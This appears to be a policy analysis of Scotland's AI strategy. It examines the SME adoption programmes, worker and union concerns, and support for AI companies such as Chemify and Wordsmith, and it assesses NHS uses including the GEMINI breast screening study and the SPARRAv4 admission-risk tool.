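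Two entries in Find Business Support, the government's directory of help for firms, illustrate this support. One was a two-day course in central Edinburgh in January 2026, where business leaders assessed whether their firm was ready for AI, matched possible uses to their goals and began a plan. The other was a short project in which specialists worked on a real problem using the firm's own data. It might produce a simple dashboard, an analysis of operations or a lightweight prediction tool. Some of this is ordinary data analysis, which is a sensible place to start because a firm can't forecast its sales with AI if half of its orders are in a paper notebook.

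The Scottish Government reports in the strategy that more than 500 SMEs engaged with the programme and more than 120 senior leaders took part in leadership training. More than 160 companies received hands-on help, mentoring or money to explore an idea, and more than 80 identified and scoped a first use for AI. These groups probably overlap. Five months later, the Scottish Government's *Supporting businesses to harness AI* gave the total as more than 1,000 businesses "helped". The strategy came out eleven days before the programme closed, so businesses that joined late may account for part of the increase. A looser definition, such as counting everyone who attended an event, could account for the rest.

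Dividing the £1 million by each of these numbers gives very different costs:

| Measure | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses helped, August 2026 count | More than 1,000 | Under £1,000 |
| SMEs engaged, March 2026 count | More than 500 | Under £2,000 |
| Companies given hands-on help, mentoring or exploration funding | More than 160 | Under £6,250 |
| Firms that scoped a first use for AI | More than 80 | Under £12,500 |

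Each row divides the whole budget, but some of the money went on roadshows and courses for other firms, so the last two rows overstate the cost. Even £6,250 would buy only about a week of a consultant's time. The programme was cheap, and most firms that took part can't have received much.

The programme was also very small compared with the number of firms it was meant for. Scotland has roughly 350,000 SMEs, counting sole traders, so 1,000 is about 0.3% of them and 500 is about 0.14%. Many sole traders would have no use for a course on AI strategy, but even if only a tenth of all SMEs were realistic candidates, the programme reached less than 3% of those.

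This makes it unlikely that the programme contributed much to the rise in AI use across Scotland. The share of businesses using AI rose by 6.2 percentage points in the six months before the programme began, by 3.5 points in the six months it ran, and by 4.6 points in the three months after it closed, when no national scheme was open to new firms. The survey is too noisy for the differences to mean much, but businesses were clearly adopting AI at a fair pace on their own.

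### EGG Lighting

The government's main example of what the programme can do is EGG Lighting, a Scottish manufacturer that refurbishes light fittings and adds smart controls and digital tracking. Its staff were already using AI ad hoc. The Scottish Government says the programme helped the firm move to planned use across the business, with guidance for staff on what data they could safely put into the tools.

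The firm's marketing team drafts content with AI and takes about 60% less time to prepare it. The workshop replaced paper forms with AI-assisted digital ones, which save 30 to 40 minutes on each delivery and make products easier to trace. Developers build working dashboards in days instead of weeks. The firm estimates its total "cost avoidance", meaning money it would otherwise have spent, at £40,000 to £60,000, and it has increased its output without hiring more staff.

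If those savings are real and the programme caused them, it was a bargain. Twenty firms saving £50,000 each would cover the programme's cost, and that is only one in eight of the companies that received hands-on help, mentoring or funding. But the savings are EGG's own estimates, and there is no comparison with a similar firm that got no support. EGG was already experimenting with AI and might have made the same savings a few months later without the programme. Some of the gain could also have come from replacing paper with a digital form, with or without AI. The government presumably chose EGG as an example because it had done well. Its case shows that a useful change can follow the support, but MSPs can learn very little from it about the typical result among the more than 160 companies.

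### The second programme

The strategy promised a "renewed and expanded" programme as an early action by AI Scotland. Holyrood's *AI business adoption programme opens for second year* (2026) reports that the National AI Adoption Programme for SMEs opened for its second year on 19 August 2026. This was nearly five months after the first programme closed, with only about seven months left in the strategy's first year.

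Ben Macpherson, then innovation minister, announced the £1.8 million at Border Biscuits, a family firm in Lanark that uses AI to monitor its production lines and forecast sales. Business Gateway, the advice service that councils run for new and small firms, now provides the support alongside the enterprise agencies and The Data Lab. CIAT's *AI support for SMEs in Scotland* (2026), a notice to architectural technologists, lists mentoring, workshops, webinars, specialist advice, leadership development and help carrying out plans. Grants are available only "in some areas".

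The second programme seems to be aimed at firms that are further along. South of Scotland Enterprise's *Programme Re-Opening Soon* describes it as being for businesses ready to move beyond early exploration and use AI more actively. In the findings that Lochhead answered, MSPs on the Economy and Fair Work Committee had called for a "bold, actionable plan" that would go beyond awareness and training, and warned that modest short-term funding would not be enough. The new programme is a step towards such a plan, but its funding is still modest and lasts only one year.

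At the first programme's cost of £1,000 to £2,000 per firm, £1.8 million would support between 900 and 1,800 businesses. Helping a firm change how it works takes much longer than running a webinar, so if the second programme does go deeper, it may have to help fewer firms than that. The government hasn't said how it will handle this trade-off between the depth of support and the number of firms helped.

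The same programme includes the AI Leadership Academy, which the strategy commits the government to piloting for leaders of SMEs. South of Scotland Enterprise says the academy will help them spot where AI could add value and adopt it responsibly, but doesn't give the course length, curriculum or number of places. The first programme already trained more than 120 leaders, so the academy could be a substantial new course or a new name for what The Data Lab was teaching in January, and either would fulfil the commitment.

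The strategy also promises a standardised AI readiness tool for SMEs, social enterprises and public bodies by 2027. Such tools are usually questionnaires about a firm's data, skills and systems that produce a score and advice on what to do next. If every business completed the same questionnaire before getting help and again a year later, the government would have the before-and-after data that the first programme lacks. The action plan covers the tool in one line and doesn't mention this use.

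Local parts of the programme can be small. Two schemes in the Highlands and Islands, a region that covers about half of Scotland's land, can take up to 55 organisations between them. Highlands and Islands Enterprise launched both in September 2026 (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Two new AI initiatives for business launched in the Highlands*). One is an adoption programme with up to 15 places for firms ready to take practical steps. Its workshops were to run from 29 October, starting with an event in Inverness, until January 2027. The other offers 40 organisations an online session with an AI specialist to discuss where AI might be useful to them.

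### Does this kind of help work?

Surveys of businesses give conflicting results on whether AI has benefited them so far. Turner, on the technology site Digit, reported Bank of Scotland research in which 96% of Scottish firms using AI said it had raised their productivity, and 32% said it had raised their profits. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the United States, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

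The gap exists partly because the surveys counted different groups. The bank's percentage covers only firms that use AI, and a manager who has just paid for a new tool has some reason to think well of it. Yotzov and colleagues also found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which alone would explain much of the gap. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years. That forecast may prove too low, because AI has become considerably more capable since they answered, but it is much more modest than the claim that 96% of firms already see gains.

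Neither survey tested whether government support makes a difference. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms and compared them with a control group. The better management practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. So outside advice can work, and the firms had not been adopting these practices without it. But those large firms received intensive help from professional consultants, which is very different from an online session or a two-day course.

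The Scottish Government could run its own test fairly cheaply. Some parts of the programme have a fixed number of places. If too many firms apply, the agencies could choose among the suitable ones by lottery and, a year later, follow up both the firms that got a place and those that didn't. Fifteen places in Inverness would be far too few to learn from, but a few hundred across the country might be enough to detect a large effect on whether firms use AI. An effect on productivity would be harder to detect, because productivity varies so much between small firms for other reasons.

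Without a test like that, it is reasonable to expect the programme to speed things up for some of the firms that get hands-on help and do little for those that only attend an event. That could easily justify £1.8 million. But it would not noticeably raise Scotland's productivity unless the programme became many times larger or other firms copied the ones it helped.

### What the strategy offers workers

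The strategy bases its promises to workers on Fair Work, the Scottish Government's policy that workers should have an effective voice, opportunity, security, fulfilment and respect. It aims for workers to have the skills to cope with AI by 2031 and to "benefit from improved job quality and security". The Scottish Government also argues that Fair Work helps adoption, because firms that involve and train their staff will use AI better. This argument has some merit, because workers usually know best which parts of their job waste time, and they are more likely to say so if they don't expect to lose their jobs as a result.

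Fair Work is a policy, not a set of legal rights. Employment law is reserved to Westminster, so the Scottish Government can't require private employers to consult staff before bringing in AI, or to retrain anyone whose job it replaces. But it can attach conditions to its grants, and since 2023 it has generally required recipients to pay at least the real Living Wage and give workers a proper channel for their views. An SME that gets a grant for an AI project should have to meet those conditions. They don't apply to a firm that receives no grant, such as one that only sends its director to a workshop or buys AI with its own money.

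Even where the government has this influence, the strategy includes no actions that use it for AI in particular. Ministers could ask firms that receive AI grants to show that they had discussed the project with staff, and to say what would happen to anyone whose work was automated. Macpherson said in August that firms should adopt AI "in line with Fair Work principles", but added no new condition.

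The first-year plan offers short, modular courses in AI literacy, covering practical uses, ethics and how to check that a system works properly. The Scottish Government cites research showing acute skills shortages in small businesses, and says that many firms offer no data or AI training to executives or staff. It also counts 5,700 job adverts in Scotland in the year to June 2025 that asked for at least one AI skill. A short course could help an office worker use AI in an existing job, but it would be much less useful to someone who has lost that job and needs a different one. The plan's section on adoption and skills contains no retraining scheme for people in that position.

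### The Future Jobs Panel

The government plans to respond to larger changes in work through the Future Jobs Panel, one of the ten key actions. The panel's one-line published remit is to "assess AI's workforce impact and guide national skills planning". Lochhead described it to MSPs as a way to support "workforce engagement and planning", which suggests that workers would have some part in it, though neither description guarantees trade unions a seat.

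A panel makes sense as a first step. The Scottish Government's *Scottish economic bulletin* (2025) calls the future path of AI and its effects "highly uncertain", and retraining thousands of people for jobs that AI might also change would be a mistake. But the panel will need information that nobody in Scotland collects routinely. The committee's witnesses wanted the government to encourage businesses to report which roles AI was likely to affect, but the action plan includes no such reporting.

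The government has until the end of March 2027 to set up the panel. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any members or meetings. Even if it meets the deadline, the panel's advice will come too late to shape much of the first phase and will mainly inform the plan for 2027–29.

### What unions object to

Unions have objected mostly to how employers introduce AI, and much less to the technology itself. Bev Laidlaw is president of the Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), which represents civil servants across the UK, including in Scotland. In *The challenge of AI*, Laidlaw (2026) accepts that AI could take over repetitive tasks and improve services, but worries that employers will use it mainly to cut costs, so that productivity gains lead to fewer staff and harder work for those who remain. Laidlaw also objects to AI systems that monitor staff or influence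 hiring, promotion and discipline, and wants people to make every decision that affects workers. The union's 2026 conference instructed its leaders to negotiate an agreement on AI.

Laidlaw was writing about the civil service as a whole, but the concern applies to the Scottish Government too. It has a five-year plan for a "smaller" civil service with AI and automation at its centre, according to a headline on O'Sullivan's site, FutureScot. Staff could reasonably ask how that fits with a promise of greater job security.

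In the private sector, Aegis the Union's *AI Starts with Workers* sets out a similar position for finance workers. Aegis says it isn't opposed to innovation, and that the people who will use a technology should have a say in how their employer introduces it. It surveyed its members in the summer of 2026, planned to spend the rest of the year talking to employers, and is campaigning for legislation.

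Scottish ministers can easily agree with nearly all of this, because an effective voice for workers is already the first element of Fair Work. But the unions want something they can enforce, and the government's reply does not offer that. A new legal duty on employers would have to come from the UK Parliament, though the Scottish Government could negotiate an agreement with its own staff and put stronger conditions on its grants without Westminster's permission.

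### Is AI costing Scottish jobs?

So far, few Scottish businesses say they have cut staff because of AI. In Scottish Government surveys, 4.5% of firms that were using AI, or weren't sure whether they were, reported a smaller workforce as a result in December 2025, and 6.2% did in March 2026. The whole survey covers about a thousand firms, so each percentage probably represents a few dozen businesses at most, and the increase may be due to chance.

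These percentages leave out firms that don't use AI. If the share of firms answering "not sure" was between zero and the 18.6% implied for SMEs a year earlier, about 2% to 3% of all businesses with ten or more employees had cut staff because of AI by March 2026. The survey question doesn't show how many jobs each business cut. The results also exclude finance, where Aegis has its members, and the public sector, where PCS has its members.

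They also miss the jobs that firms decide not to create. EGG Lighting increased its output without hiring, and would truthfully report no reduction in headcount. If many firms did the same, jobseekers would notice first, especially young people applying for junior posts.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% rise. Most firms could manage a fall that small by not replacing people who leave, so a Future Jobs Panel that looked only at redundancies could miss most of it.

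## Can Scotland build and keep its own AI companies?

The Scottish Government wants more AI to be made in Scotland, by companies that stay there as they grow, so that less of the benefit goes abroad.

The Scottish Government writes that the excellence of Scotland's university research "is not converting into economic impact at the scale it should". Its main evidence of this excellence is that five Scottish universities were in the UK's top 30 for AI research output in 2025. Five in 30 is about twice Scotland's share of the UK population, but the government's source for the ranking is Studocu, a website where students share notes. Edinburgh's history of AI research, which goes back to a group founded in 1963, is better evidence.

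The claim that Scottish companies struggle to grow has more support. Dealroom's 2026 report on Scottish deep tech, which covers companies built on new science or engineering, counts more than 200 young companies but only five scale-ups, which have proved their product and are expanding fast. Every country has far more start-ups than scale-ups, so this ratio would be more informative if compared with Denmark's or Ireland's. The report's only unicorn is Exscientia, an AI drug-design company that began at the University of Dundee, moved its headquarters to Oxford and merged into an American rival, Recursion, in 2024. The University of Edinburgh's *How data is transforming Scotland's startup sector* describes the same pattern of promising companies relocating or selling up before they reach full size.

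MSPs on the Economy and Fair Work Committee had asked the government to explain why growing a company in Scotland is so hard. The strategy doesn't explain this, but in it the government promises a national assessment by 2027 of what AI companies need, covering compute, data, talent, investment and exports. The government is due to pilot its main remedy, an accelerator, in the same year, so it may have to design the accelerator before the assessment is finished.

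### How many AI companies are there?

The Scottish Government says Scotland has an estimated 296 "AI focused companies", including research institutions, innovation centres and technical consultancies. The number of Scottish businesses that make and sell their own AI must be lower, because a university laboratory is not a company and a consultancy may only install other firms' software. The government doesn't define "AI focused" or break the figure down. At the launch, according to FutureScot, Lochhead rounded it up to 300 companies.

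The count comes from a 2026 report that The Data Lab and the consultancy Optimat wrote for Scottish Enterprise. The government calls the report independent, although The Data Lab and Scottish Enterprise are both partners in AI Scotland. The report is probably part of the study that The Data Lab's *Exploring the case for a Scotland-wide Artificial Intelligence Cluster* (2026) announced in January. That study was meant to find out whether Scotland has enough AI organisations, and enough interest among them, to support a national cluster. A broad count suits that purpose, because universities and consultancies belong in a cluster. It is much less suitable as a measure of business leadership, the heading the government put it under.

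Public data may allow a better count. The Bayes Centre's *Scotland Launches Game-Changing Data Platform to Unlock Millions in Global Investment* describes an open database, set up with government help, of Scottish start-ups, scale-ups and established private companies. Anyone could use it to count the AI companies that have raised money, and repeat the count each year to see whether the number is growing.

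### The case for sovereign AI

Ministers also want Scottish AI companies to give the country more control over the technology. "Sovereign AI" means that a country controls the compute, data and models it relies on. If a hospital depends on a foreign supplier, that supplier can raise its prices, withdraw the product or obey an order from its own government to cut the hospital off. The Scottish Government argues that home-grown companies would help protect sensitive data, keep skilled workers in Scotland and give the country some say in how people use AI. It cites a McKinsey survey in which 71% of global leaders called sovereign AI an existential or strategic imperative. The survey is evidence that leaders support sovereign AI, but not that a country of 5.5 million people can achieve it.

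Scotland has almost no chance of building its own leading general-purpose models. David Tuck, chief executive of the Scottish software firm Waracle, conceded at the launch that Scotland was unlikely to compete with the American giants, and suggested using their technology to build Scottish successes. A public body can instead download an open model and run it on its own computers, which keeps its data on site and means nobody else can switch the model off, though it would still depend on a foreign developer for the next version. Scottish companies can also make smaller models for particular jobs, as Malted AI in Edinburgh does.

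Compute is only slightly easier, because the chips come from abroad and an American-operated data centre in Lanarkshire is still subject to American law. Data is the strongest part of the case, since Scottish public bodies already hold the records.

Home-grown companies are also an unreliable route to sovereignty, because their owners can sell them. The UK Government can block the takeover of an AI company on national security grounds, but the Scottish Government cannot. Scotland can realistically aim to avoid depending on any single supplier, and to be good enough at a few things for other countries to depend on it.

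### Semiconductors

The government's plans for semiconductors are already close to that second aim. The roughly 50 companies in the field have an average annual turnover of about £24 million, based on Scottish Enterprise figures. Much of their business has little to do with AI, since their specialisms include image sensors and parts for cars and spacecraft.

Scotland's niches in AI hardware are in the parts around the processor. They include photonic links between processors, which use less energy than copper wiring over longer distances, and advanced packaging, which joins several chips so that they work as one. Quantcore, in Glasgow, makes superconducting components, which lose very little energy and may one day be useful in AI hardware as well as quantum computers. None of the firms the government names makes general-purpose AI chips, and the government doesn't propose that any should.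 A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of pounds.

These choices are sensible, but the three first-year actions on semiconductors are modest: consulting an advisory board, aligning existing support with the field's strengths and planning for its workforce.

### What the government offers AI companies

The scale-up accelerator, which is to match companies with experienced entrepreneurs, is the only one of the ten key actions aimed mainly at growing AI companies. In his letter to MSPs, Lochhead listed three existing schemes for growing companies, run by Techscaler, Scottish Enterprise and Barclays, and promised that anything new would add to them. The accelerator pilot will therefore need to offer something specific to AI, such as help with data or computing costs. In August 2026, the Scottish Government was still saying that AI Scotland would back promising AI businesses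 in future. The government has promised only to "explore" a second accelerator, linked to the Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone.

The Venture Creator is a pilot for universities that would bring together "all the essential elements of commercialisation", according to its short published description. These would probably include patents, early funding, a first customer and someone to run the company, who may be the hardest to find. One contributor to Dealroom's report says that scientists and engineers with an entrepreneurial mindset generally don't make the best chief executives, and the report recommends structured programmes to form founding teams. The Venture Creator would address a real gap if it found managers for promising research.

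The national cluster scheme would support groups of related organisations that benefit from being near one another. The government promises to develop financial support for clusters, and has decided to treat AI as a technology that serves every cluster. A Data Lab survey asking whether AI should play that role closed on 18 March 2026, two days before the strategy came out. Ministers may have seen early findings, but they can't have had much time to consider the full results. The decision is still reasonable, because a legal software company and a chemistry company may each have more in common with their customers than with each other, though both need engineers, investors and compute.

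Techscaler, the government's main programme for start-ups, predates the strategy and offers founders training and mentoring. Its new task is to work with public agencies to make Scottish AI companies more visible to foreign investors. The Scottish National Investment Bank, which the Scottish Government owns, can invest its own money. The government says the bank supports innovative companies and looks for expert co-investors, but the action plan gives it no AI fund, target or new task.

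The Scottish Government promises to work with the owners of existing computers to make them more accessible to others. The largest public machine in Scotland will be at the £750 million UK National Supercomputing Centre, which the University of Edinburgh will host. The UK Government, which cancelled an earlier £800 million plan for Edinburgh in 2024, is paying for the centre, so Scottish ministers don't control its budget or who gets to use it. The university already hosts ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, which mostly serves academic researchers. A start-up near such a machine can work with a university team or hire people who know how to use the machine, but being in Edinburgh won't give it priority. The strategy doesn't say how much computing time Scottish companies could expect.

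### Chemify: from laboratory to factory

Chemify makes molecules with robots. Its software works out how to produce a compound, the robots carry out the reactions, and the results help to improve the next attempt. Lee Cronin, a chemistry professor at the University of Glasgow, founded the company in 2019. According to the Scottish Government, it has cut development times from months to days in selected projects.

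Public money has helped at several stages:

| Date | Step | Amount | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | First large funding announcement | £36 million | Private investors from several countries and a UK Government programme |
| June 2025 | Opening of the "Chemifarm", an automated laboratory in Maryhill, Glasgow | £12 million | Included UK Government support and £1.1 million from Scottish Enterprise |
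| October 2025 | Series B funding round | Over $50 million | Mainly American investment funds |
| September 2026 | Expansion in Glasgow | £89.9 million | £67.9 million from Chemify, £16 million from Scottish Enterprise, £6 million from the UK Government |

The first row is from Labmate Online's *Scottish Company awarded £36 Million to advance Digitisation of Chemistry* (2023), and the second is from Chemify (2025). Adding the amounts together would count some money twice, because a company uses money raised from investors to pay for its buildings.

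FutureScot's *Glasgow-based AI drug discovery firm raises £89.9 million in new funding round* (2026) treated the full £89.9 million as new funding. Business Quarter's *Chemify secures £89.9m Glasgow expansion* (2026) shows that it is the cost of a programme, with £22 million of public support. The expansion includes a new global headquarters and could create up to 300 jobs, which would cost the public about £73,000 each if all 300 were created. Scottish Enterprise's £16 million for Chemify is nearly nine times the budget of the second AI adoption programme for SMEs.

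The strategy credits Chemify with creating more than 180 skilled jobs. When Chemify opened its £12 million laboratory, the Chemifarm, nine months earlier, the company said the site would create 60 jobs and safeguard more than 50. Both claims can be true because the first covers the whole company and the second covers only the Chemifarm, but the 180 jobs are not all the result of that laboratory.

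Chemify is good evidence that a Scottish university can produce an AI company that builds things in Scotland. But it took six years from its founding to open its first factory, longer than the strategy will last. Scottish Financial Review's *US funds invest $50m in Glasgow Uni spinout Chemify* (2025) reported that the company also planned to open a site in Silicon Valley. Chemify has so far stayed in Glasgow as it grows abroad, and its specialised laboratories make it harder to move than a software company.

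### Wordsmith AI: fast growth in two countries

Wordsmith AI, which launched in Edinburgh in January 2024, makes software for companies' in-house lawyers. Its AI agents handle routine requests, and lawyers approve anything that needs judgement. The Scottish Government correctly says that the company reached a $100 million valuation in 18 months. Tech.eu's *Wordsmith AI raises $25M for agentic legaltech* (2025) reported that a June 2025 funding round, in which Scottish Enterprise took part, valued the company at more than $100 million.

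A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it. If they pay $25 million for a quarter of the shares, the company is worth $100 million on paper, even if it has earned very little. At the launch of the strategy, FutureScot reported, Lochhead described a company that had grown "from zero to $100million", a phrase that doesn't distinguish valuation from earnings. According to FutureScot, the company itself, Wordsmith, was the source of the claim that no Scottish start-up had reached such a valuation faster. The strategy says only that this is "believed" to be so, while Lochhead's letter to MSPs states it as fact.

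Wordsmith has since raised another $84 million, with $70 million in June 2026 and $14 million in August, bringing its total to $114 million, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Wordsmith Celebrates $14m Series B Extension* (2026). The company doesn't disclose its valuation. If investors bought between 10% and 20% of it for the $70 million, as is common at this stage, it would be worth $350 million to $700 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold for a unicorn. Wordsmith says its revenue grew 14-fold in a year and more than 500 companies use its software.

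Much of the new growth will be in America. Highland Europe's *Wordsmith Raises $70m to Bring Legal Work Back In-House* (2026) says Wordsmith will "double down on the US market" and grow towards 300 staff worldwide by the end of the year. It had about 170 in August, according to Coverager's *Wordsmith raises $14 million led by Intact Private Capital*. Wordsmith has offices in London and New York, and its announcements now carry the dateline "New York and Edinburgh". The law firm that advised its lead investor calls it "Wordsmith AI Inc." in *Latham Advises on Wordsmith's US$70 Million Series B* (2026). "Inc." is an American company suffix, so the parent is probably registered in the United States, as many start-ups with American investors are.

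Scottish Legal News' *Edinburgh-headquartered Wordsmith AI raises $70m* still places the company's head office in Edinburgh, and Wordsmith has good reason to sell in America, the largest market for legal software. Harvey, its best-known American competitor, had raised more than $1.5 billion by September 2026 (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*), about 13 times as much as Wordsmith. For Scotland, the useful measure is how many of Wordsmith's 300 jobs will be in Edinburgh, which the company has not disclosed in its funding announcements.

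### Is money the problem?

Finance had not featured much in the committee's AI hearings, but MSPs said it had come up throughout their work since 2021 as one of the biggest barriers to growing a start-up. They asked for the strategy to address it. Lochhead replied that the government would work with partners to find ways round the barrier, and pointed to Wordsmith as a recent success. Wordsmith's success in raising money doesn't answer the committee, because it doesn't show what is stopping other companies.

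The government could reply that good companies do find investors. Chemify's 2025 funding round attracted more money than the company sought, and Wordsmith raised two rounds within about a year. If Scotland is short of companies that investors want to back, rather than short of money, coaching and introductions are the right tools, and a new public fund would mostly support weaker firms. But ministers chose to celebrate these two companies, so they may not be typical. The planned assessment of company needs could test the argument by including firms that failed to raise money or moved away to get it.

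The source of the money may also affect where a company grows. Chemify and Wordsmith both raised their largest rounds from investors outside Scotland, and both then planned to expand in the United States. They might have expanded there anyway because of their customers, but a Scottish investor with a large stake would have a reason to argue for putting the next laboratory or engineering team in Scotland. The Scottish National Investment Bank could be that investor, but the strategy sets aside no money for it to invest in AI.

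## Where do Scotland's public services already use AI, and does it work?

Scottish public bodies already use AI to help staff remove personal details from documents, and the health service has long used statistical predictions to identify patients at risk of emergency admission. A charity uses AI to find urgent cases in an energy advice service. AI did well in a breast screening test, though the largest claimed savings come from a simulation. The Scottish Government lists four health projects in the strategy's section on public services. One is a London trial that had not begun recruiting by June 2026, and another was still in development that spring.

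### Breast screening in Grampian

The GEMINI project tested Mia, a commercial AI tool that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer. The Scottish Government says Mia detected "12% more breast cancers than standard practice" and, based on modelling, could cut clinicians' workload by up to 30%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller increase of 10.4%. Ordinary screening found 106 cancers in 10,889 women, and Mia helped to find another 11. The paper came out ten days before the strategy, so the government may have used a preliminary result.

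In ordinary screening at NHS Grampian, two people read each woman's mammograms, and a third decides when they disagree. GEMINI kept this system in place from February to October 2023 while Mia read the same images in the background. If Mia suggested recalling a woman whom the human readers had cleared, two or three senior readers reviewed her images, with the suspicious areas outlined, and decided whether to call her back for more tests. The 11 extra cancers were therefore found in real patients. Because this check came on top of the usual readings, it increased the workload by 6%.

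The workload saving comes from a simulation in which Mia replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need to come back. Together with the extra check, this would have cut the number of human readings by up to 31% while keeping the recall rate almost unchanged. The 31% figure is based on one senior reader doing each extra check. GEMINI used two or three, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%. The simulation also assumes that people would read images just as carefully if they knew that often no colleague would check them.

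GEMINI covered one tool in one region. A fault in an old IT system stopped the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, and the tool's own rules excluded another 1,260. The fault probably didn't distort the result, because ordinary screening found cancer at almost the same rate in the affected and unaffected groups. Because of the exclusions, the gain across all women who attend screening would be smaller than 10.4%.

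Four of the 11 extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. The researchers did not yet have the three years of follow-up that would show how many cancers both Mia and the human readers had missed. At least one author was affiliated with Kheiron, the company that made Mia, but Kheiron had no access to the workspace where the NHS and university team did the analysis.

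A Swedish trial makes GEMINI's results more believable. The randomised trial of about 80,000 women, which De Vries and colleagues cite, used a different AI system and also found one more cancer per 1,000 women, with 44% less work reading mammograms. A UK-wide trial called EDITH will test AI in breast screening at more sites, according to SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

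The strategy also credits the Grampian research with notifying patients faster. Labmate Online's *AI boosts breast cancer detection by over 10%, study shows* (2026) reports that the wait could fall from 14 days to three, but GEMINI's published results do not include waiting times.

### What does an extra detection cost?

GEMINI shows how a screening tool can find more disease but also raise more false alarms. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the ordinary readers had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer.

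For each extra cancer found, the senior readers reviewed about 122 women's images and recalled five women, four of whom had further tests but no cancer diagnosis. Ordinary screening at the same centre has a similar rate, recalling between four and five women for every cancer it finds. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. Those that the team timed took at most 18 hours in total, though each needed two or three people.

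Without the senior readers, the balance between cancers found and healthy women recalled would have been much worse. If the service had recalled every woman Mia flagged, the total number of recalls would have nearly quadrupled. Further tests might have found a few more cancers, but well over a thousand healthy women would have had an anxious wait.

The balance also depends on how suspicious an image must look before Mia flags it. The researchers used a fairly sensitive setting with real patients and simulated a stricter one:

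| Setting | Women flagged | Women recalled | Extra cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, simulated | 896 | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| More sensitive, used live | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 44 |
| Difference | 449 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The stricter setting would have produced 3.5 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Switching to the more sensitive setting found one more cancer but added nine false alarms and 449 reviews. Many people would accept that to find a dangerous tumour early, but fewer would accept it to find one that might never have caused harm. The company supplies the settings, but the health service has to decide which trade-off it wants.

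### Predicting emergency admissions

SPARRA, short for Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission, is the health service's most established prediction tool. Every month, Public Health Scotland calculates a score for almost everyone in the country that estimates their chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. GPs can look up a patient's score and decide with the patient whether extra care would help. The first version dates from 2006 and the third from 2012.

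*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes SPARRAv4, the fourth version of SPARRA, which the team built from the records of about 4.8 million people. The tool combines several machine-learning models and looks for prescriptions and diagnoses that tend to occur together. They wrote that Public Health Scotland would deploy it nationwide.

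SPARRAv4 and the previous version were both tested on records kept out of the training data. When comparing a randomly chosen person who had an emergency admission or died within the year with one who didn't, SPARRAv4 gives the first person the higher score 79.9% of the time, against 78.1% for the previous version and 50% for guessing. This small improvement adds up over a whole country. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked at highest risk, SPARRAv4 picked out about 4,000 more who were later admitted.

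The Scottish Government describes SPARRAv4 as "improving patient outcomes and reducing pressure on A&E", but Liley and colleagues did not test either claim. They estimated that, if a fifth of admissions are avoidable, GPs using SPARRAv4 could prevent 3,000 admissions by helping about 1,500 fewer patients than they would need to with the old score. A correct prediction can prevent an admission only if a GP sees it, has time to act and can offer something that works.

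Acting on the predictions can also make later predictions misleading. Imagine 1,000 patients with the same lung condition, of whom 400 would normally have an emergency admission. The old score identifies them as high-risk, their GPs give them extra care, and only 300 are admitted. A new model trained on those records would estimate their risk at 30%, when it is 40% for patients who get no extra care. The underestimate would be larger if the GPs had prevented more admissions. If the new score then replaced the old one, GPs might give these patients less attention, and admissions would rise back towards 400.

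Liley and colleagues suggest showing GPs the higher of the two scores. This makes the predictions slightly less accurate overall, but it protects patients whose risk looks low only because they received help as a result of their old score. The same problem makes SPARRA hard to evaluate from ordinary records, because a prevented admission looks the same as a wrong prediction. A fair test would compare GP practices that act on the scores with similar practices that don't.

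### A London trauma trial

AI-TRiPS predicts life-threatening complications, such as severe blood loss, in badly injured patients. It uses information that ambulance crews collect and shows the trauma team its predictions before the patient arrives, but doctors still choose the treatment.

The strategy lists the trial under Scotland's public services, but the trial is taking place in London. Queen Mary University of London leads it, and its £1.8 million in funding comes from a US military medical research programme. The University of Aberdeen is a partner, but no Scottish hospital is listed as one.

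The trial has a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every hospital starts with standard care and switches to the AI tool at a randomly chosen time. Researchers can then compare each hospital before and after the switch, and compare hospitals that have switched with those that have not. The University of Aberdeen's *Can AI ease the pressure in front line emergency care?* reports that there are four major trauma centres. With so few, it may be hard to separate the effect of the tool from other changes at one hospital.

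AI-TRiPS has not reported any results. On 8 June 2026, its registry entry, *Clinical Evaluation of an AI Risk Prediction System (AI-TRiPS)*, still listed the trial as "not yet recruiting". It aims to enrol 1,200 participants, and the main data are expected in June 2027. The main outcome is how accurately doctors judge risk and how confident they feel. Pat outcomes are secondary, so even a successful trial might not show that the tool saves lives.

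Some earlier evidence supports the idea. *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (2025) found that a machine-learning system did well against expert clinicians outside hospital at predicting clotting problems and the need for a blood transfusion.

### Looking for dementia in eye scans

NeurEYE aims to estimate a person's risk of dementia from a photograph of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. The retina shares blood vessels and nerve pathways with the brain, and high-street opticians already photograph it. If the software worked, an optometrist could refer someone with worrying signs to a specialist for diagnosis.

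The researchers' main asset is their data. By November 2025, SCONe, the Scottish network that collects the images, had delivered almost 1.5 million of them from about 132,000 people to a secure national research system (SCONe, 2026). The strategy's figure of "nearly 1 million" scans was already out of date. Public Health Scotland had linked nearly 800,000 of the images to health records.

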